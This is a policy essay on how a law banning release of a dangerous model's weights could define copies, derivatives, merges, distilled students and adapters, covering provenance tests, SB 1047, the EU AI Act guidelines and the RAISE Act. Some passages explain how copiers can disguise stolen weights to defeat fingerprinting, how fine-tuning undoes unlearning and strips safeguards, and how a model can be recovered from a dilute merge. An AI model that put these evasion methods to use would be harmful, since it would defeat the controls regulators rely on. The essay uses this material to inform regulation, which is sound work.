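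The losses are also uneven, and whoever prunes the model can influence which abilities suffer. The software runs sample text through the model and keeps the experts that contribute most to processing it. Benazir and colleagues made several pruned copies of Qwen3.6-35B, each with 30% of the experts removed, and changed only the sample text. The copy pruned with general web text scored 0.281 on a programming test, while the one pruned with mathematical text scored 0.720. Similarly, in the Lithuanian study, pruning with English samples eroded the models' Lithuanian. A developer might choose sample text to remove a dangerous ability from M, but pruning alone doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will go. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026), scores on safety and ethics tests stayed broadly stable when researchers removed up to half of the experts.

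### Three definitions of a copy

A law could count a file as a copy of M if it has the same bits, if it behaves the same within some tolerance, or if it descends from M's weights. Suppose a regulator has to classify these files:

- a 4-bit copy of M;
- a heavily pruned copy of M that can no longer help anyone design a virus, the ability that worried the legislature;
- a model that another company trained from scratch on similar data and that behaves much like M.

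| File | Same bits | Same behaviour | Descent from M's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | Not a copy | Copy | Copy |
| Heavily pruned copy | Not a copy | Probably not a copy | Copy |
| Independently trained model | Not a copy | Copy, if similar enough | Not a copy |

Matching bits is the easiest test to apply. A program calculates a hash of the file, a short string that changes completely if a single bit changes, and compares it with the hash of the original. A repository could check uploads against a list of hashes and would almost never accuse anyone wrongly. But it would miss the 4-bit copy, and even a full-size copy in which someone had changed one weight. The regulator could quantize M with the common tools and add the hashes of the resulting files to the list. That would catch people who use the default settings, but anyone who picked other settings would get a file whose hash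 isn't on the list.

A behavioural definition would catch the 4-bit copy whatever its format. Its first weakness is that the result depends on how skilfully the weights were compressed. If a copy could differ from the original by up to two points on reasoning tests, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B would count as a copy, because it lost 0.9 points. The round-to-nearest version, also 4-bit and made from the same weights, would not count, because it lost 11.3 points.

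The result also depends on the choice of test. When Benazir and colleagues pruned Qwen3-30B to 44 GB, its average score fell by 4.3 points, but its programming score fell by almost 13 and its score on school mathematics rose slightly. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that some pruned models can pick the right answer from a list but can't produce it when a user asks directly. A regulator would call such a model a copy if it used multiple-choice tests, but might not if it used open questions.

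The behavioural definition also fails to cover a damaged copy that can be repaired. Someone could publish a 2-bit version of M that fails every test and leave recipients to restore it with further training. Only the restored model would count as a copy under the definition, not the published file.

The same definition is also too wide, because it can count a competitor's independently trained model as a copy. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of two small open models, Pythia-1.4b and a sibling that the same developers had trained separately on nearly the same text. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity was 0.798. A model fine-tuned from Pythia-1.4b scored only 0.771. Any threshold low enough to include the fine-tuned model would also include the independently trained one.

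Judging by descent correctly counts the 4-bit file as a copy of M and the independent model as a separate one. The result doesn't depend on how well somebody compressed M or whether a competitor has caught up with it. If the competitor's model is as dangerous as M, the mandate should cover it in its own right and make its own developer responsible, because calling it a copy of M would blame the wrong company.

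A definition based on descent from M would cover the heavily pruned copy, although publishing it may harm nobody. If so, a ban would keep researchers and small companies from using a harmless model. Without a lower limit, the definition would also cover a file with a handful of M's numbers, a problem that belongs in the discussion of fragments. For pruned models, the law could allow an exemption if the publisher shows that the dangerous ability is gone and that others could not cheaply restore it. Showing that the model fails to answer a few questions about viruses would not be enough, because it may still recognize answers that it can no longer write, and further training might bring the ability back.

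### Comparing the weights

A regulator whose case relies on a file's descent from M has to prove that descent. The file doesn't record where its weights came from, and a publisher can change the name and the documentation. If M's developer cooperates and the suspect file is public, an examiner can compare the two sets of weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's internal units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and swapping any two of them, along with all their connections, would not change the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so similar units end up in unrelated positions in two separately trained models, but a descendant usually keeps its parent's order.

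The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions. If the models are independent, every order of the pairs is equally likely. The examiner can therefore calculate a p-value, the probability that two independent models would match this well. The calculation is valid whatever data the developers used.

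Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

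This first test fails if someone reorders the units or changes the architecture. Reordering takes no retraining and doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test, which compares two sets of signals inside each layer that any reordering should affect in the same way. It still detected the relationship when the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. It also worked on pruned models, identifying which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make a model with 3 billion weights and finding matching layers in a version of Llama 2 that others had cut from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion. A heavily pruned copy of M might therefore still be recognizable.

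The drawback of the second test is that its p-values are no longer exact, though on 141 independent pairs they behaved as exact p-values should. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and tested them at four stages, getting p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. A court that used the 5% threshold common in social science would have found a false match at the last stage. A much stricter threshold would still detect the related models, which gave values below 10^-60, and mass screening would require one. If a regulator checked a million unrelated files with a threshold of one in a thousand, it would falsely accuse about a thousand publishers.

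Other researchers measure the similarity between models' fingerprints, which are compact summaries of their weights or internal signals. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its fingerprints stayed stable after quantization or pruning and clearly separated related models from unrelated ones. *SELF* (2025) counts two models as related if the distance between their fingerprints is below 24. All the pruned relatives it tested fell below that limit, and the fine-tuned relatives had distances under 13. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two existing fingerprinting methods, REEF and CREF, gave widely varying scores to different descendants. A distance is also harder to explain to a court than a p-value, because someone has to choose the limit from a sample of known models,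 and a new kind of model may not resemble that sample.

Besides compressing a model, a copier can reorder or rescale its weights, which *FNF* (2026) points out can defeat simple comparisons without changing the model's output. A descendant can also be larger than its parent. *FNF* discusses SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. A developer can prepare for such disguises by adding a hidden fingerprint to the model before anyone copies it, but pruning may damage the fingerprint. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that its own fingerprint succeeded 72% of the time after one type of pruning and less than 30% of the time after three others. It still calls the signal reliable because the chance that a marked model scores higher than an unmarked one stayed above 0.74. That may be good enough to start an investigation, but at 0.74 the ranking would be wrong in about a quarter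 of comparisons.

For these reasons, a match is much stronger evidence than the absence of one, which may only mean that the copier disguised the file well.

### When only the answers are available

Sometimes an examiner can't see the suspect weights, such as when a company steals M, compresses it and sells access to it under another name. Researchers call tests for this situation "black-box" tests because they use only the model's responses.

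*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model is descended from another. It checks whether the suspect model's answers resemble the original's more closely than unrelated models' answers do. In trials on over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the descendants, and 90–95% of the models it identified as descendants really were.

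With those rates, a positive result would be weaker evidence in a search of the whole market, where descendants of M are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 services, 20 of which secretly use M, with a test that catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. The regulator would catch 17 descendants and wrongly accuse about 100 companies. The two Pythia models looked similar under this method, so the companies most at risk of a false accusation are those that trained on the same data as M's developer.

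Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid that problem by using the order of the training data. A model retains text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text. The examiner takes passages from the original developer's training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether passages used later in training tend to get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, so the examiner can again calculate an exact p-value.

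The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of open models with between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an error in the documentation of one Pythia model. Its makers had described it as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the pattern matched the version with duplicates.

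The method requires the examiner to have the developer's training data in its original order, which few companies would hand over. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The examiner also had to run up to five million tokens through some of the suspect models. A match shows that two models share a training sequence, which doesn't prove that they share weights. For example, several Pythia models of different sizes match the same sequence because they were trained on it separately. This would rarely matter for M, whose data is secret, but it could mislead a court about models with public training data.

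A suspect who knows about black-box tests can also prepare for them. *Stemma* (2026) presents another such test, but it assumes that the provider hasn't altered the model or its interface to evade detection, and a company that had stolen M would have a strong reason to alter them.

### A presumption of descent

Zhu and colleagues' tests show that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Even if the weights match perfectly, prosecutors would still have to show how the suspect got M, and most of the evidence for that is in the suspect's own records.

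A legal presumption would address this by treating descent as proven until the other side disproves it. The clause might read:

> If an approved comparison of weights shows that a file shares an origin with a covered model, a court shall presume that the file descends from that model, unless the person who made or published the file shows that it has another origin.

Someone who trained a model from scratch can usually rebut the presumption with training logs, intermediate checkpoints and bills for computing time, which a thief would find hard to forge. The presumption therefore puts the burden on the person who can most easily produce the evidence.

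The presumption could still wrong several kinds of people. Suppose M's developer started from a public model and another company fine-tuned the same one. The two models' weights would match because of their shared origin, though neither would be a copy of the other. The law should let the second company rebut the presumption by pointing to the public model and documenting its own training. A hobbyist who merged files from a repository may have no records at all, and a business may have bought a model from a supplier who lied about its origin. Neither should pay a penalty merely because they can't trace a history that somebody else hid, though the regulator could still order them to take the file down.

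A company could also abuse the presumption by slightly altering a rival's public model and presenting the result as its own earlier work. The tests would find a genuine match, and the rival would have to defend itself. The law could prevent this by requiring developers to deposit a hash of each covered model with the regulator when they finish training it. A hash can prove that a particular file existed on a particular date, which would help to settle which of two related models came first. Nobody can work out the weights from a hash, but it can't be used to find compressed copies.

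How far the presumption goes should depend on the stakes. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume an element of a crime and leave the defendant to disprove it. An American statute could therefore use the presumption for takedown orders and civil penalties, but prosecutors in a criminal case would have to prove descent beyond a reasonable doubt, with the test as one piece of evidence.

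Black-box results are too uncertain to trigger a presumption, but they could trigger a duty to investigate. In the diffusion rule, BIS similarly listed helping certain foreign customers to train controlled models as a "red flag" for cloud companies, and wrote that the company should then ask whether the customer intended to export the model. Under a mandate, a black-box match could allow the regulator to demand that an independent examiner compare the weights in confidence. If the company refused without a good reason, a court in a civil case could count the refusal against it.

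## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

A definition based on descent covers the 4-bit and pruned copies of M, because both consist of M's weights in reduced form. It is harder to apply when someone builds on M. A hospital may train M further on medical text, a hobbyist may blend it with another model, and a competitor may train a new model on M's answers. The result may eventually differ so much from M that treating them as the same model no longer makes sense, and a non-release mandate needs a rule for when that happens.

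### What a descendant inherits

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, usually in much smaller steps, so a weight of 0.3400 might end up as 0.3397. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture and most of the same knowledge and skills. It gains some new abilities and may lose some old ones. It may also lose its safeguards, because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests only near the end of training, and a little more training can undo that.

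The test cases are two versions of M, one that a hospital group fine-tunes with 10^24 operations and one that a software company fine-tunes with 7 × 10^25. By the six-operations rule, the hospital group can train on about 417 billion tokens, or 0.5% of M's original training, and the company on about 29 trillion, or 35%. Some laws also depend on cost. At $2.50 an hour for a rented processor that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the hospital group pays about $1.7 million and the company about $122 million. M's original training would have cost about $347 million at the same price.

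Merging combines the weights of two or more models without training. The simplest method averages the numbers in matching positions. If a weight is 0.40 in a medical version of M and 0.44 in a legal version, an equal merge sets it to 0.42. Averaging separately trained models usually produces a useless model because their units are in different orders. A working merge that contains some of M is therefore likely to consist of M and related models.

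Distillation trains a new model, called the student, to imitate M's answers without copying M's weights. The student can differ from M in size and architecture, and it learns mainly what those answers cover. A student trained on M's legal advice would learn little about viruses.

A model can get its weights from one model and some of its abilities from another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The resulting models' weights are modified versions of Llama's or Qwen's, but much of their skill at reasoning comes from R1.

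### How existing laws and licences define a derivative

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse. It failed in September 2024 after the governor vetoed it, as the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows. It would have barred developers from making a covered model or a "covered model derivative" available to the public if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists four kinds of derivative:

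- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with changes made after training that are "unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding three times 10^25 integer or floating point operations", at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

If the fine-tuning took 3 × 10^25 operations or more and cost over $10 million, the result was a covered model in its own right, and whoever fine-tuned it became its developer. The company's version of M meets both conditions.

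The hospital's version would not have counted as a derivative on its own. It used far fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, but it cost only $1.7 million, and a fine-tuned copy had to cost more than $10 million to count. At the assumed price, the bill would have covered fine-tuned copies as derivatives if they cost between $10 million and about $52 million, which excludes nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. The hospital's version would have become a derivative only when someone combined it with other software, such as a chat program.

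The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. The bill's separate rule for heavily fine-tuned models would have had no purpose if, as one could argue, the hospital's version was itself a covered model because its weights had gone through more than 10^26 operations in all. The wording also confused specialists. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, gave the limit for fine-tuned derivatives as "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, when the bill said "not exceeding".

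The definition was meant to leave responsibility for small modifications with the original developer. The essay *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* says that most open models are derivatives and would have had no requirements of their own. If someone started from Llama 3, it says, "the safety question is Meta's". But the developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it "controlled". *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (Meyer and Tsang, 2024) warned that it might be unclear which derivatives those were once a model was public.

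The European Union also uses compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. Under its AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model must document it and meet other duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too when the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification's training compute is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". A third of M's compute is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so the software company becomes a provider but the hospital doesn't.

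If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the threshold for the model's legal class. M is in the class of models with systemic risk, so the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify M would be a provider if M's developer had kept the original compute secret, but not if the developer had disclosed it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

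The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. The Commission treats all later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If M's original provider had done the company's fine-tuning, the result would still count as M.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The definition also included any model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, in supervised learning to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent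 capabilities".

The bill counted only the cost of a model's "final training run". The hospital's final run cost $1.7 million, so its version was probably not a frontier model, although M was. The company's version would have qualified at $2.50 per processor-hour but not at $2, which would have put the cost of the run at $97 million. The 8-billion-weight student from the earlier example, trained on a trillion tokens, half of them generated by M, would also have been exempt because its training cost only about $83,000. Its maker would have needed 60 times as much computing to reach $5 million.

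According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the 2025 text in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The amendment, introduced as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole article before it applied to anyone and removed the language on distillation. A model's compute now includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". By this measure, both versions of M are frontier models, with totals of 2.01 × 10^26 and 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

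But the duties apply only to a "frontier developer", someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a frontier model. On the most natural reading, neither the hospital nor the company has used enough. This does little harm in a disclosure law, since M's developer must still report on M. But if a release ban applied only to frontier developers, the same definition would allow the hospital to publish its version, even though the law counted that version as a frontier model.

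Licences for open models define derivatives more widely, because the companies want their conditions to also apply to models built from the original. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, "Model Derivatives" include modifications of the open Gemma models, works based on them, and any model to which someone transfers patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". This covers distillation, but Gemma's outputs are not themselves derivatives. The OpenRAIL licences, a family of open licences that forbid certain harmful uses, have nearly the same definition. Neither definition contains a compute threshold.

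The licence for Meta's Llama models mentions "derivative works" but has no comparable definition. Its widest duty, in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, is that anyone who uses Llama or its "outputs or results" to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name before distributing it. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* contains the same clause. The duty does not depend on the new model's purpose or resemblance to Llama, so a single page written by Llama among a trillion tokens of training data would seem to trigger it.

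The table applies these texts to M's descendants, as if M's developer had used the three licences.

| Text | Hospital's version (10^24) | Company's version (7 × 10^25) | 8-billion-weight student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not a derivative if read literally, unless combined with other software | Covered model in its own right | Not covered |
| EU guidelines | M's developer remains the provider | The company becomes a provider | A new model with its own provider |
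| RAISE, 2025 text | Probably not covered | Covered if the last run cost over $100 million | Not covered, because it cost too little |
| RAISE, 2026 text | Frontier model, but probably no duties for the hospital | Frontier model, but probably no duties for the company | Not covered |
| Gemma and OpenRAIL licences | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |
| Llama licence | Must carry M's name | Must carry M's name | Must carry M's name |

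### Why a compute test does not work for release

The Commission's reasons for using compute are good, but they concern who should be responsible for the changes and don't show that the original model is no longer in the file. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the risks that such a large modification adds, so the modifier should assess them. It set the limit as a fraction because training on the same data takes more operations in a larger model.

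Suppose a non-release mandate used the one-third line to decide when a descendant stops being M. Developers would then be freer to release a version of M the more compute they used to improve it. The hospital could not publish its version. The company could publish its version if the law then counted only the company's own 7 × 10^25 operations, which are below a threshold of 10^26. Anyone could then download a model that started as M and still has most of its abilities, along with whatever the company added.

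Zhu and colleagues matched a model to its parent even after the model had been trained on 750 billion more tokens. The extra data was over a third of the original amount, and because the two models were the same size, so was the extra compute. The model's maker would have been a provider under the Commission's criterion, although the weights still clearly matched.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 contained a version of this loophole. The draft, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, did not count a model as a "derivative model" if it was fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original computing power. The company's version, at 35%, would therefore not have been a derivative of M. The final bill closed the gap by covering heavily fine-tuned models in their own right. As a similar safeguard, the Commission presumes that a model modified from one with systemic risk also has high-impact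 capabilities. A legislator who copied the thresholds without these rules would reopen the loophole.

Compute also measures how much work went into training, not how much the weights changed. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each adjustment during training. If the company sets this rate close to zero, it can perform 7 × 10^25 operations and leave the weights almost unchanged. Passing the one-third threshold this way would cost about $116 million for M, which would deter most people. But a mandate might cover a small model because of its capabilities. If that model has 8 billion weights and took 10^24 operations to train, a third of its compute would cost only about $580,000.

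A mandate can do without an upper limit on derivatives with little downside. M's descendants could then stay under the ban long after M's contribution had become trivial, but almost any descendant with enough further training to make M's share negligible would exceed the threshold on its own, so the mandate would cover it anyway. For example, if someone trains M further with 4 × 10^27 operations, 20 times its original compute, M's original training accounts for less than 5% of the total, but the further training alone exceeds the threshold. Models built on weights that were lawfully public from the start are a separate case, and the diffusion rule gave their makers an allowance for extra training.

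The definition could read:

> A model derives from a covered model if its maker produced any of its weights by copying, adjusting or combining the weights of the covered model, or of a model that derives from it, however much training followed.

Under this clause, both the hospital's and the company's versions derive from M. A compute threshold can still determine separately who must test and document them.

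### Chains of descendants

The clause includes derivatives of derivatives because most derived models are built from several earlier models. A company might fine-tune M to follow instructions better, a second company might train the result to write code, and a hobbyist might merge that model with a medical version.

Thresholds work badly for such chains. Suppose four companies fine-tune M in turn, each starting from the previous company's version and using 2 × 10^25 operations. Together they use 8 × 10^25, or 40% of M's compute, which is more than the software company used alone. But each uses only 10%, so none becomes a provider under the European guidelines. SB 1047 did not make clear whether successive rounds of fine-tuning counted together. If they did, the second company would have pushed the total past 3 × 10^25 and arguably turned the model into a new covered model; otherwise, all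 four versions would have remained derivatives.

A definition with no compute limit avoids this arithmetic, but people at the end of a chain may not know that they have a descendant of M. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* advises companies to check the provenance and licensing history of third-party weights "to the extent possible", particularly when someone has modified them. Even a careful buyer could miss that a supplier three steps back had used stolen weights.

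As with the presumption of descent, the law could require such people to take the file down without penalizing them. A published list of known descendants would give everyone a way to check. If the mandate stopped covering M because equally capable models had become public, it should also stop covering M's descendants, unless they were covered in their own right.

### Merges that contain a small share of M

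Anyone who knows the recipe for a merge and has the other model can undo the blend and recover M, even if the merge is only 5% M. A drafter might exempt merges below some share, such as 10%, because the result may seem hardly M at all, but this would allow releases from which M can be recovered.

Suppose the law forbids releasing the weights of model M, and P is a public model with the same dimensions. One weight is 0.300 in P and 0.340 in M. In a merge of 95% P and 5% M, that weight is 0.95 × 0.300 + 0.05 × 0.340 = 0.302. A recipient can subtract P's share, 0.285, and divide the remaining 0.017 by 0.05 to get 0.340. The same calculation works for every weight. It multiplies any rounding error by 20, but the publisher can store the merged weights with more digits. M's developer could therefore publish a file that was nominally 95% P, and the public could extract M from it within hours.

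M was trained from scratch, so averaging its weights with P's would probably produce a model that doesn't work and is useful only for hiding M. If a merge containing M does work well, the other model in it is probably also a descendant of M, such as the hospital's version. The nominal 5% then means little, because the remaining 95% also comes from M.

Under the Commission's guidance on counting compute, the total for a merged model includes the compute used to train every model whose weights went into it. A merge with 5% of M would therefore count all 2 × 10^26 operations used to train M. This exaggerates how much of M's ability the merge has, but it prevents people from diluting M to get below a threshold. A release ban should likewise cover merges that contain any share of M. It could make an exception if the publisher showed that the merge lacked the covered ability and that nobody could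 recover M from it.

### Versions with dangerous knowledge removed

M's developer might want to publish a version that can't help anyone build a weapon. It could make one by "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge or abilities. Unlearning usually takes very little compute, so under a one-third test the safer version would still count as M and be banned, whereas the company's more capable version could be released. A better test would depend on whether the removal lasts.

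Most unlearning doesn't last. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested leading methods for removing harmful abilities against 11 kinds of attack, including several that change the weights. They found that an attacker could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and training a large model takes many thousands. A model that fails every question about viruses when its developer publishes it can therefore answer them again the same day, after someone fine-tunes it.

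*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. The researchers trained models to imitate another model that had never seen the unwanted information. These near-perfect imitations quickly regained the lost ability when fine-tuned, because training had changed how they answered but left the underlying ability in the weights. When the researchers instead trained a new student from random weights on the unlearned model's outputs, the ability was much harder to restore. To save compute, they also developed a method that partly scrambles a copy of the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then distills the unlearned model into that copy. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version of this method produced a model as robust as one retrained without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the compute.

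Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times what models protected by existing post-training methods could resist. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

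This is the best of the three results for a developer that wants to publish, but the attack was small by a state's standards. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the six-operations rule, or about nine hours on the processor assumed above. Real training would be less efficient, but the computing would still be cheap. An attacker would find it harder to get suitable text and to tell whether the model's answers were right.

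The exemption suggested for pruned copies could therefore extend to these versions if independent testers fail to restore the dangerous ability with a specified amount of fine-tuning. The regulator would have to choose that amount with real attackers in mind and raise it as computing gets cheaper. It should also require a wide safety margin, in case a better attack appears after the developer publishes the weights.

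### Whether to include distilled models

If the definition leaves out distilled models, M's developer could get around it by training a student model on M's answers until it was nearly as capable as M, then publishing the student without releasing any of M's weights. If the mandate is meant to keep M's abilities out of public hands, publishing the student would defeat that purpose as surely as publishing M would.

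If the law treated every model trained on M's outputs as a derivative, much as Meta does in its naming clause, the ban might cover most new models within a few years. M's customers publish its answers in articles, software and forum posts, which other developers then collect as training data without being able to tell which text M wrote. The ban would also affect ordinary customers. A clinic that used M to label 20,000 appointment notes and trained a small program to sort new ones would have made a derivative of M, even though customers under a non-release mandate are supposed to be able to use the hosted service and keep what it produces.

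Existing texts suggest ways to narrow the definition. Google's purpose condition would exclude the clinic, whose program isn't meant to perform like M, and a developer who unknowingly collected M's text from the web. The regulator would have to prove intent, though records of millions of systematic questions to M would be good evidence. New York's 2025 test required similar capabilities and a compute cost above $5 million. That would exclude small projects, but it might also exclude a cheap student model that was good only at designing viruses, because it cost too little and lacked M's general ability.

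A law could also cover students by counting the parent's compute, but regulators have disagreed about whether to count it. The diffusion rule added all of M's training compute to the 8-billion-weight student's total, bringing it to more than 2 × 10^26 operations. For distillation, the Commission excludes the parent's training compute and counts only the operations for unpublished training data and for the student itself. By that method the student's total is about 4.5 × 10^23, around 450 times lower, though neither total indicates whether the student can do anything dangerous.

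Safety is also an argument against treating every student as a derivative. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, distillation into fresh weights made the removal of an ability harder to reverse. If the law automatically classed the student as M, a developer would have less reason to use distillation than to use ordinary unlearning, which takes less work but is easy to reverse.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, objected that the original RAISE Act would require developers of open models to anticipate harms from distilled models as well as from their own, although they can't control what others build. Under a non-release mandate, M's developer has more control because it runs the service, but it still can't know what a customer will do with a few thousand harmless answers. Cooley notes that some open-weight licences already restrict the use of outputs to train competing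 models. Those terms are contracts, so they may not bind someone who finds the outputs on the web.

Distilled models are better left out of the definition of a derivative and judged individually on their capabilities. If a distilled model can do what the mandate is meant to prevent, the mandate should cover it, whoever made it and however little it cost. A developer that distils its own covered model should have to submit the result for testing before publishing it, since the developer knows where it came from. Under this rule, the clinic could publish its sorting program without asking anyone.

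## Adapters, weight differences and partial weights

Besides complete models, people share files that can't be run until someone combines them with other files. A hospital might publish only the changes it made to M, or a developer might publish one layer out of a hundred. The definition of a derivative would miss most of these files because it applies only to models.

### The mathematics of an adapter

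Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, which together form an adapter:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the computer can add each number in it to the matching number in W.

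With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row. If B contains 1, 2 and 3, and A contains 0.01, 0 and −0.02, their product is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Row 2 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Row 3 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.06 |

The adapter's six stored numbers produce a grid of nine changes, but only a grid in which every row is a multiple of the same row.

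The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For a matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 and a rank of 16, B and A have 262,144 numbers each, so the adapter has 524,288, about 0.2% of the matrix's 268,435,456. If all of M's weights were in matrices of this size, an adapter for the whole model would take up about 1.6 GB, compared with M's 800 GB.

B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training then adjusts only B and A. With a rank of 4 and only some matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. A user can keep the adapter separate or add BA to W. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that merging them does not slow the model down. The merged file is an ordinary fine-tuned model and so a derivative of M, but the separate adapter may not be, because its maker trained B and A from scratch without copying or adjusting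 any of M's weights.

An adapter's size is a poor guide to its effect. On a model with about 7 billion weights, ordinary adapters range from 2.5 million numbers at rank 1 to 81 million at rank 32, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, for a model of that size. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2. Such tiny updates worked well only with reinforcement learning, and the researchers suggest that the model may have seen similar problems in its original training. The 13 numbers may therefore have brought out a skill the model already had. This does little to reduce a regulator's concern, because an adapter that removes safeguards also brings out abilities the model already has.

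### Public, stolen and lawfully held base models

An adapter only corrects the base model's calculation, so it can't work without that model. The 13 numbers depend on the base model even more directly, because the software multiplies them by matrices it derives from the base model's weights. An adapter made for M is unlikely to help with an unrelated model, even one with the same dimensions.

The effect of publishing an adapter therefore depends on who has the base model. If the base model is public, anyone can immediately produce the adapted version, so publishing the adapter amounts to publishing that version. This matters if the law doesn't cover the base model but would cover the adapted version, for example because the extra training gave it a dangerous ability. A law that applied only to complete models would let the developer of the adapted version publish the adapter alone.

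If M's weights exist only on its developer's servers, the public cannot use an adapter for M. If M leaks, anyone with a stolen copy can apply the adapter. Publishing an adapter before the leak does no harm at the time, so the law should judge the publication by what was available then and rely on takedown notices after the leak. Anyone who posts an adapter after the leak should be liable if they knew or had reason to know that copies were circulating, because the adapter gives people with stolen copies a new version of M.

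The recipient may also hold M lawfully. For example, sending an adapter to an approved evaluator that has M gives the evaluator a second model, which may be the one it was hired to test. The permission to hold M should specify whether it covers adapted versions.

### Weight differences and the LLaMA derivatives of 2023

A weight difference is a file made by subtracting an old model's weights from a new model's, one by one. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.3400 to 0.3397, the difference is −0.0003. Unlike an adapter, the file has as many numbers as the model.

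In the spring of 2023, several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models, but Meta's licence did not let them pass on the results. In March, Vicuna's developers published their first version as the difference between its weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to LLaMA's weights. They did so to comply with the licence, according to the code page of their FastChat project. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* says that the file "cannot be used directly". Stanford released its Alpaca-7B model the same way.

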